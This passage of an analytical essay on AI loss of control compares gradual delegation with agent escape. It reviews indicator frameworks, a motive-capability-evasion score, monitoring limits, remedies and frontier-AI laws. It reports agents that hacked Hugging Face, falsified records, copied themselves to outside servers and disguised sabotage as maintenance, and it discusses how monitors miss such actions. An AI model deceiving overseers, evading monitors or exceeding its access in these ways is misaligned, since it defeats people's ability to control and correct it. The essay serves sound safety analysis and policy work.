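*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, February 2026), a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, proposes a warning system. The method comes from intelligence agencies, which list in advance what an enemy would do before an attack and then look for evidence of it. The paper has seven indicators, which are behaviours that could signal loss of control. Documented evidence that one of these behaviours has occurred is called an indication.

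| Indicator | What it covers | What it could show about delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursuing misaligned goals while seeming aligned | Nothing, if the agents are obedient |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable users, or working with other AI systems to get round human control | Whether AI talks people into handing over more |
| Deception | Creating false beliefs by misstatement or omission | Whether AI hides poor results from the people relying on it |
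| Self-preserving behaviour | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | Nothing, if people never try to stop the system |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, permissions, data or human help beyond what is allowed | Nothing, because people authorise delegated resources |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing an unintended goal that worked in training | Whether automated targets have drifted from what people want |
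| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually losing alignment over successive deployments | Changes in the model, but not in how people use it |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found evidence of all seven indicators across experiments, academic research and real deployments. They define warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 0, nobody has observed any indicator. At level 1, indicators have appeared only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator. Level 3 covers consistent patterns across deployments. At level 4, incidents are widespread, several indicators occur together, AI strategically conceals its conduct, and people suffer measurable harm. At level 5, the means of control are fundamentally compromised and attempts to correct the system fail.

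The attack on Hugging Face is hard to place on this scale. It began inside a test, which points to level 1, but it hit a real company and involved concealment and unauthorised access, which are marks of level 4. The scale is based on the assumption that incidents in research stay contained. Like any count of incidents, the scale also depends partly on how many agents companies run and how much they disclose.

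The freight company would have stayed at level 0 throughout, because its agents did nothing covert, took nothing they weren't given and never resisted correction. This follows from how Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define loss of control, as an AI system diverging from its authorised constraints until the operator can no longer prevent or reverse the results. They also expect loss of control to emerge gradually, as models gain influence over decisions and over social and economic life. But much of that influence could come through authorised use, which their indicators mostly leave out.

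### Multiplying motive, capability and evasion

A framework published in November tries to combine such signs into one score. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, start from theories of crime, which explain harmful conduct by motive, ability and weak control occurring together. They score AI models on three factors and multiply the results:

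loss-of-control score = misaligned motive × harm-enabling capability × monitoring evasion

Huang and colleagues used 29 sets of tasks to measure 13 aspects of motive, capability and evasion in 13 models. Motive covers curiosity beyond the assigned task, self-preservation, power-seeking, bias in favour of AI, and sycophancy, which here means seeking people's approval at the expense of truth or safety. Capability covers autonomy, hacking, and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Evasion covers awareness of the situation, hiding abilities, deception, persuasion and sabotage.

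To test whether the score predicts failures, the researchers also put the models through 20 simulated scenarios, each with 20 variants, for 400 cases in all. In one scenario, an agent short of memory can kill another agent's program and call it routine maintenance. A model failed a case if it achieved the harmful objective and a monitor running on GPT-4.1 missed it. Models with higher scores failed more often, with a correlation of 0.84 (1 would be a perfect match). For individual scenarios rather than each model's average, the correlation was 0.57, so the score accounted for about a third of the variation.

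The score also provides information that a measure of capability does not. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were about equally capable, but Gemini was more prone to fail, which Huang and colleagues attribute to a difference in evasion. Letting Alibaba's Qwen models reason before answering raised both their capability and their scores for misaligned motives.

The correlation of 0.84 is weaker evidence than it appears. With 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.54 to 0.95. Huang and colleagues also built each scenario by combining aspects they had scored separately, so some correlation was to be expected. Some scenarios also put strong pressure on the models. In one, the model had instructions to keep a hidden copy of a dangerous program, so the result partly tests whether it would obey a bad order. The score may rank models well in simulations without showing how close any of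 them is to a real loss of control.

Multiplying the factors makes the whole score low if any one of them is near zero. A model that scores 0.5 for motive, 0.8 for capability and 0.5 for evasion gets 0.2. If its motive score is 0.01 instead, it gets 0.004. This is reasonable for escape, because even a very capable model won't work against its operators if it has no reason to. Adding the factors instead would give a capable but well-behaved model a high score.

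Multiplying the averages of several risk factors can underestimate the rate of dangerous runs when the factors tend to occur together. Suppose that in one run in ten, a model has the motive, the ability and a way past the monitor, and in the other nine it has none of them. Each factor averages 0.1, so the product is 0.001, but the true rate of dangerous runs is 0.1, a hundred times higher. A company planning to launch thousands of agents needs to know how often the factors coincide, and can't learn that from the three averages.

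A low evasion score is also reassuring only if someone is checking the agents' actions. Huang and colleagues measure how well a model gets past a monitor that audits every completed run. Suppose a company reviews only a fifth of its agents' actions and catches half of the bad ones among them. It catches 10% of all bad actions, and the other 90% get through even if the agents have no skill at evasion. Measuring the share of bad actions that nobody stops, instead of monitoring evasion, would reflect how people oversee the agents and so cover cases in which delegation helps a misaligned agent.

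It would still miss delegation on its own. The freight company's agents had no misaligned motive, so their score would be close to zero whether or not the company checked their work. Sycophancy and persuasion are the aspects most relevant to obedient systems, since an agent that flatters people or argues well may lead them to defer to it. But the tests measure the agent's behaviour, so the result would be the same whether or not the company could replace the agent. A near-zero score therefore supports the claim that a model won't try to escape, but it is almost no evidence about whether people are losing control by relying on the model.

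### Observations that fit both accounts

Even the right measurements often fail to show which account applies. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favors one explanation over another. It is the probability of the observation if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds, so an observation with a ratio near 1 barely helps to choose between the explanations, however alarming it is.

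Suppose investigators visiting a company consider two explanations for what is happening there. Under "delegation only", obedient agents have taken over the work and people have stopped checking it. Under "hidden escape", at least one agent is also working against its operators. Before looking, the investigators give delegation only a probability of 90% and hidden escape 10%. All the numbers here are made up.

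The investigators find that the share of actions people review has fallen from a half to a twentieth in a year, with no recorded incidents. This is typical of delegation, so they give it a probability of 60% under delegation only. They give it 40% under hidden escape, because an agent that was hiding something would also avoid incidents, and people would relax around it too. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, which raises the odds of delegation only from 9 to 1 to 13.5 to 1, and its probability from 90% to 93%. The investigators have therefore learned almost nothing about whether the company's agents are obedient, even though its checks on them have nearly disappeared.

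Suppose they had instead found a server running the company's agents that nobody remembers approving. This is a typical sign of escape, and they put the chance of finding such a server at 30% under hidden escape. But people who have stopped checking work often stop keeping records too, so they put the chance at 10% under delegation only. The discovery is three times as likely under hidden escape, so the odds in favour of delegation only fall from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1. Delegation only is still the more likely explanation, at 75%.

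A closer look at the same server could show which account is right. Suppose the records show that an agent opened the account with a password nobody had given it, and listed the server under a false name. Investigators who had already found the unexplained server might give such records a probability of 60% under hidden escape and 3% under delegation only. The ratio is now 20, and the probability of hidden escape rises to 87%. The investigators needed to know how the agent got the server, because the server's existence fitted both explanations fairly well.

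Where access came from is therefore one of the observations that best separate the accounts, provided that the agents can't edit the records.

An order to stop or change course also separates the two accounts. If the agents obey at once and the company then can't serve its customers, the problem is delegation. The problem is escape if the company could manage without the agents but they keep running, or stop and start again elsewhere. Both can be true. Obedience alone is weak evidence against a hidden escape, because an agent with copies elsewhere could let people switch off the ones they know about. During the shutdown, investigators should check whether power use, network traffic and spending fall by as much as they would if every copy had stopped.

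One test is to state the rule that an agent broke and run the task again. If the agent stops breaking it, as happened for Yang and colleagues, the cause was probably a gap in the instructions. Careless delegation is a weaker explanation if the agent finds a new way round an explicit rule, or obeys it only when it expects an audit. But better behaviour after a clear instruction doesn't prove that an agent is harmless. It may still do harm that no instruction forbids, as Mythos 5 did when it attacked a stranger's project.

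For a whole economy, the corresponding test would be for competitors to take the same work back from AI systems at the same time. If the systems complied and the costs were modest, people would still have been in control. If the systems complied fully but the costs were ruinous, the result would support the delegation account. If the systems obstructed the attempt, it would support the escape account. A single industry could try this for a week, but no industry has done so.

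## What each account says should be done

Most remedies for delegation aim to keep people able to take decisions back from AI. For example, an industry that worked without AI for a week would find out how much it relies on AI, and its staff would get some practice at managing without it. Remedies for escape aim to stop a misbehaving agent at one of the seven steps it would have to complete. Several measures do both, but some reduce one danger by increasing the other.

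### Keeping people able to take decisions back

The easiest remedy is to have people approve plans instead of single actions. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than actions, which suggests that people can more easily form a view on a plan. Approving plans also makes better use of their attention. Someone who approves 300 actions a day at ten seconds each could instead give ten plans five minutes each in the same 50 minutes. If the freight company's directors had stopped looking at individual prices but kept a quarterly decision on pricing policy, including how it treats small customers, they would have known what to change in the fourth year.

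The rejection rates don't show that reviewing plans prevents more harm. A plan leaves out most of what the agent will do, so something still has to check the actions. People may also go along with a well-argued plan, as the analysts in Anthropic's trial did. Writing down what they want before they see the plan might help, though it would use up some of the time saved.

Stix and colleagues propose limits that don't depend on anyone's attention. Rules based on capabilities are hard to write, because researchers disagree about which capabilities make loss of control possible and at what level they become dangerous. But people already decide where to use an AI system and what it can reach, so the framework covers the system's deployment context, affordances and permissions. The deployment context is the environment together with what the system is used for. An AI that transcribes old documents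 for an army and one that helps select targets both work in a military environment, but only the second is in a high-stakes context. Affordances are the means by which a system can affect the world, such as an internet connection or an email account. Permissions determine what it may do with them. For example, a system might be allowed to read posts on a social media site but not to publish any.

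Stix and colleagues say the deployer should first consider whether a malfunction would do severe harm and spread faster than people could respond. They put critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research in this category, and would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits. The deployer should then remove every affordance the task doesn't need, work out what else the remaining ones would allow, and cut permissions to the minimum. The deployer should repeat the review at set intervals and whenever the risks change.

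The case for restricting agents' access rests mainly on reasoning, though both incidents of July 2026 fit it, since the agents could attack outsiders only because they had a route to them. The drawback is that a restricted agent does less. If every blocked action triggers a request for approval, tighter permissions will bring back the fatigue that made people stop reading the requests. Refusing blocked actions outright avoids this but leaves some work undone.

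Stix and colleagues expect the framework to weaken with time, because companies gain more by loosening the limits as systems become more capable, and future systems may persuade people to loosen them or find a way around them. The framework also leaves a gap for delegation, because the deployer asks only whether the task requires a permission, and the freight company's agents did need access to prices to set them. Pricing freight isn't an obvious high-stakes use either. A company can give each agent minimal permissions and still hand over one task after another until agents do everything.

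Regular practice without AI deals with that more directly, because it slows the loss of skills and shows when a company has reorganised itself around systems it can't do without. Stopping the agents for one week a year gives up about 2% of the annual benefit. If they save the freight company $5 million a year, the week costs about $100,000, plus any contracts lost through delays. Staff could instead price one shipment in twenty by hand all year, which would cost about $250,000 but would keep them in practice and show how their prices differ from the agents'. However, this would keep only enough staff for a twentieth of the work, so the company would still need the week without agents to learn whether it could scale up.

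The colonoscopy studies don't settle how fast experts lose skills, and neither tested whether practice prevents the loss. Chin and colleagues argue that people might keep control of what they care about even without direct control over AI systems. By that standard, the drill has to show both that the agents stop when told and that freight still gets through customs.

Drills become more expensive as reliance grows, so the companies that most need them are the most likely to cancel them. A carrier that skips drills can also charge less than one that holds them. A rule requiring every carrier to hold its drill in the same month would remove that advantage. It would also make the drill cheaper, because customers couldn't switch to a better-prepared rival.

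Kulveit and colleagues' proposals for whole societies begin with measurement. Besides the economic figures they want governments to track, they suggest recording how much widely consumed culture people still create, how complex legislation has become (a rough guide to whether people can understand it), and what part AI plays in courts, policymaking and the security forces. Measurement alone won't prevent people from losing influence, and they leave open how to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence.

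They also suggest that governments limit AI directly by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, keeping AI out of some domains, restricting its ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenues to support people and subsidise human work in key sectors. In the earlier example, a job costs $325 with a person and $70 with an agent, so a tax or subsidy would have to close a gap of $255 per job before the company kept the person. That is nearly thirteen times the $20 the company pays for the agent. The company would also gain $255 per job by evading the rule. A government could perhaps afford this in a few sectors it wants people to run, but hardly across an economy. The tax could also recreate the problem of rentier states.

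Kulveit and colleagues call such limits mostly stopgaps and put more hope in strengthening human influence. They want faster and more representative democratic processes, AI outputs that people can understand, and better tools for forecasting and collective bargaining. One such tool is a conditional prediction market, in which people bet on what would happen if a government adopted a policy. They doubt that simply giving voters more direct power would work, and admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. These proposals have the least evidence of all the remedies for delegation, partly because nobody can try them on a small scale.

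### Stopping an agent at one of its steps

Training against misaligned behaviour targets the first step, the conflicting goal. Newer Claude models behave better in tests, but some of the improvement may come from the models recognising the tests. Bengio and colleagues warn that when models can recognise tests, testing before release is less reliable, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed.

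Users lose little from such training, since an agent that stays within its permissions is usually a better product. The main side effect is that people trust the agent with more. If training cuts the rate of serious violations per agent to a tenth and companies respond by running a hundred times as many agents, the total number of violations rises tenfold.

Isolating test environments blocks the fourth step, in which the agent gets out. Stricter isolation would probably have prevented both July incidents. The latest Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) says that many recent incidents were preventable with existing methods, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. But a test cut off from the outside world reveals less about an agent that will later work in it, and may be easier to recognise as a test. Isolation also fails when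 someone misconfigures it, as in the four cases Anthropic found. And it only helps during testing, since an agent that books freight has to be able to reach the carriers once it is in use.

Laboratories locked their systems down quickly after the summer. Verma argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026) that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. Monitoring makes concealment harder and gives people time to act. The UK institute's staff acted quickly, but only after missing the first attack for three days.

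False alarms make monitoring time-consuming. Suppose that one run in 100,000 contains a serious violation, and that a monitor flags 90% of those runs and 0.1% of the harmless ones. In a million runs it raises about 1,009 alarms, of which 9 are real. At ten minutes each, one person would need about four working weeks to check them all, and would soon come to expect each alarm to be false. Programmers in much the same situation stopped reading permission prompts. A developer can use AI to sort the alarms, but then has to know whether that AI sorts them accurately.

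An independent investigation of one incident can help prevent the next. Knowing that the July agents were mainly after the scorer rather than the answers, for example, changes which repairs are needed. Investigations take staff time and put companies' secrets at risk, and most companies can decline them, or limit the questions as OpenAI did. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations asked the US Senate to make independent audits mandatory. A mandate would bring investigators into companies that don't want them, though it might also make staff more guarded.

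Emergency plans are for the last step, in which an agent resists recovery. Stix and colleagues consider these plans essential because they expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could obtain, enough access and capability to cause loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction in a perfectly aligned system. They conclude that "every deployment is a roll of the dice" unless someone can rule out such a trigger.

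That is true of any single deployment, but it doesn't make disaster inevitable. If each deployment carries a one-in-a-thousand risk, the chance of at least one disaster in a thousand deployments is 63%. But if the total risk in the first year is 1% and safeguards halve it every year after that, the chance of a disaster never exceeds 2%, however many years deployment continues. Stix and colleagues allow for this when they suggest that strong enough defences could hold off the danger indefinitely. Whether the risk falls or rises depends on how quickly defences improve compared with how quickly systems become more capable and people give them more access.

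A plan is also useful only if somebody will carry it out. If one alarm in a hundred is real, and switching off a model for a day costs its developer and customers $10 million, a shutdown is worthwhile on average only if an escape would do more than $1 billion of damage. If the customers have practised working without the model, and a day's interruption costs only $1 million, that threshold falls to $100 million. A company that has become less dependent on its agents can therefore justify a shutdown on weaker evidence that one of them is escaping.

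### Where the measures conflict

Automated review catches far more dangerous commands than tired people do, but it leaves the checking to an AI. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report that the leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in their own safety evaluations, and that people may struggle to understand and verify that oversight.

Most users would lose more than they gain by going back to manual approval. It makes more sense to have the classifier review actions while people decide what the agent is for, what it may never do, and whether the classifier is still good enough. They won't learn much about the classifier by reading a random sample of the actions it approved. If one approved action in a thousand is harmful, a person who reads 300 of them has about a one-in-four chance of finding a harmful one. Planting known bad actions gives a better estimate of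 how often the classifier misses them, for the same effort.

This arrangement keeps the human role small enough for people to perform it well, but they give up following the work in detail. On the delegation account, that is a loss the drills have to make up for.

Keeping a powerful model inside the company that built it protects the public from misuse and some accidents, and the developer can withdraw the model without disrupting any customers. But the company's own staff will use the model, probably for AI research, which Stix and colleagues count as a high-stakes context. The more the model outperforms anything on sale, the harder it will be for staff to give it up. According to Axios, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have been debating whether to keep future frontier models internal, and Anthropic has said that doing so would not make a model safe.

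Outsiders also learn less about a model that its developer only uses internally. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the state's law on frontier AI, defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party. Developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model, but they don't have to publish one for a model that only they use. Large developers must still send state officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but the law exempts these summaries from public disclosure.

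Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signatories want more examination of models before internal use as well as before release. That would close part of the gap, but to cover delegation as well, examiners would also have to find out how much of the company's research and safety work its staff could still do if they had to withdraw the model.

### Measures that help on both accounts

Reversible deployment means introducing an AI system so that people can withdraw it with known and bearable losses. At the freight company, agents might begin with a tenth of the routes and then take on a quarter. The directors would allow each increase only after staff had shown they could run the agents' current share by hand. The agents' permissions would expire on a fixed date unless the directors renewed them, and the agents would be unable to edit their own logs.

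Expiring permissions help against escape because an agent that wants to keep its access must persuade someone or break a rule, and either can leave evidence. An agent with permanent permissions only has to wait. In the delegation case, the expiry date gives the directors a regular occasion to refuse, which the freight company never had.

The main expense is keeping staff in reserve. Suppose the company's fifty pricing staff cost $4 million a year and agents can do the same work for $400,000. Keeping ten of the fifty costs $800,000, or 22% of the saving. In return, the company has people who can judge the agents' prices and train others if it needs to change course. A rival that keeps nobody can charge less, so the reserve may not last in a competitive market unless customers, insurers or regulators insist on it. People can also come to approve renewals as automatically as they approve permission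 prompts, though tying renewals to the result of a drill would make that harder.

Restricting agents' permissions helps against both kinds of loss of control too, as long as the company also limits how many tasks it hands over. The ten principles that Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues set out for managing agents include minimal privileges, auditability, interruptibility and human oversight. They note that some of these principles are well established, with tools already available to developers, while work on systems of many agents is still at the research stage. Companies can therefore already do a good deal to control a single agent, but less to control a large group of agents such as the group that attacked Hugging Face.

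I expect a cautious operator to adopt these measures first, because they are worth having whichever account is right.

### What current rules assume

Bengio and colleagues found that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and that most risk management was still voluntary. Three US states have written much of this practice into law. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define the danger in almost the same words as California's SB 53.

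All three laws apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and put the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which is the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute in one of three ways: giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

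This fits a sudden escape but hardly fits delegation. The freight company is not a developer, its agents did not evade anyone, and there was no single incident. Under the definition, a lack of human oversight matters only when the model does something that would be an attack or a crime. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so it would not apply if that government lawfully handed its own decisions to AI.

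Even escapes have to be reported only in some cases. Developers must report loss of control, or the theft of a model's weights, if it causes death or injury. They must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Otherwise, an incident counts only if a model deceived its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, and this materially increased catastrophic risk. The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to elicit it. The laboratory agent that copied itself to an outside server and hurt nobody would qualify only under this last provision, if at all. The attack on Hugging Face might qualify, because some agents falsified records during a test that was designed to elicit hacking, not deception. But OpenAI could dispute that this materially increased catastrophic risk.

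California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. New York can fine large developers up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only Illinois requires annual independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 2028, auditors with no financial interest in the company will see unredacted documents and check whether the company has met the law's requirements, including that it follow its own framework. They must also assess its internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the power to carry them out.

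That last requirement is the closest any of the three comes to addressing delegation. A good auditor might notice that the executive who signs off on safety decisions no longer understands them. But the law doesn't require a framework to deal with reliance on AI, so a company that ignored the subject could still pass.

The European Union's Code of Practice defines loss of control more broadly, regardless of why people can no longer direct a model. Stix and colleagues add that the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread through the value chain. Thousands of companies that depended on one model could meet those conditions, though the freight company alone could not. But a developer could deal with every source of risk the Code lists without asking how dependent its customers have become.

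Another part of European law does mention over-reliance. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, requires that the people overseeing a system be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. This requirement addresses the first stage of delegation, in which reviewers stop checking, but not whether their organisation could do without the system.

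LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the EU's duty to report incidents involving frontier models depends heavily on one definition, whose scope is uncertain. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes code, and hasn't said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks the legal uncertainty may be part of the reason.

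The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft in the US Congress. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, although most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Liability is a remedy for escape. A limit on growth could help with both escape and delegation, because it would apply to all competitors at once and so reduce the disadvantage of being the one company that slows down.

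| Rule | Dangerous models and incidents | Growing reliance |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Developers assess and reduce the risk of losing control of a model | The definition could include it, but the listed sources of risk leave it out |
| California's SB 53 | Published frameworks, reports within 15 days, summaries of risk from internal use | Not a listed risk |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, with reports within 72 hours | Not a listed risk |
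| Illinois audit law | Much the same as New York, plus annual independent audits | Not a listed risk, though auditors assess who holds authority inside the company |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Evaluators inside companies, liability, possible limits on capability growth | Indirect, through limits that bind competitors together |

The states could fill part of the gap without a new system. Large developers already have to summarise the risks of using their own AI internally, so lawmakers could also require them to report how much of their safety work people still check and how long they would need to resume that work without AI. Regulators of banks, hospitals and ports could ask those organisations how long they would need to resume their own work without AI. Companies could easily make these figures look better than they are, so an official would occasionally have to watch in person as they switch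 the system off.
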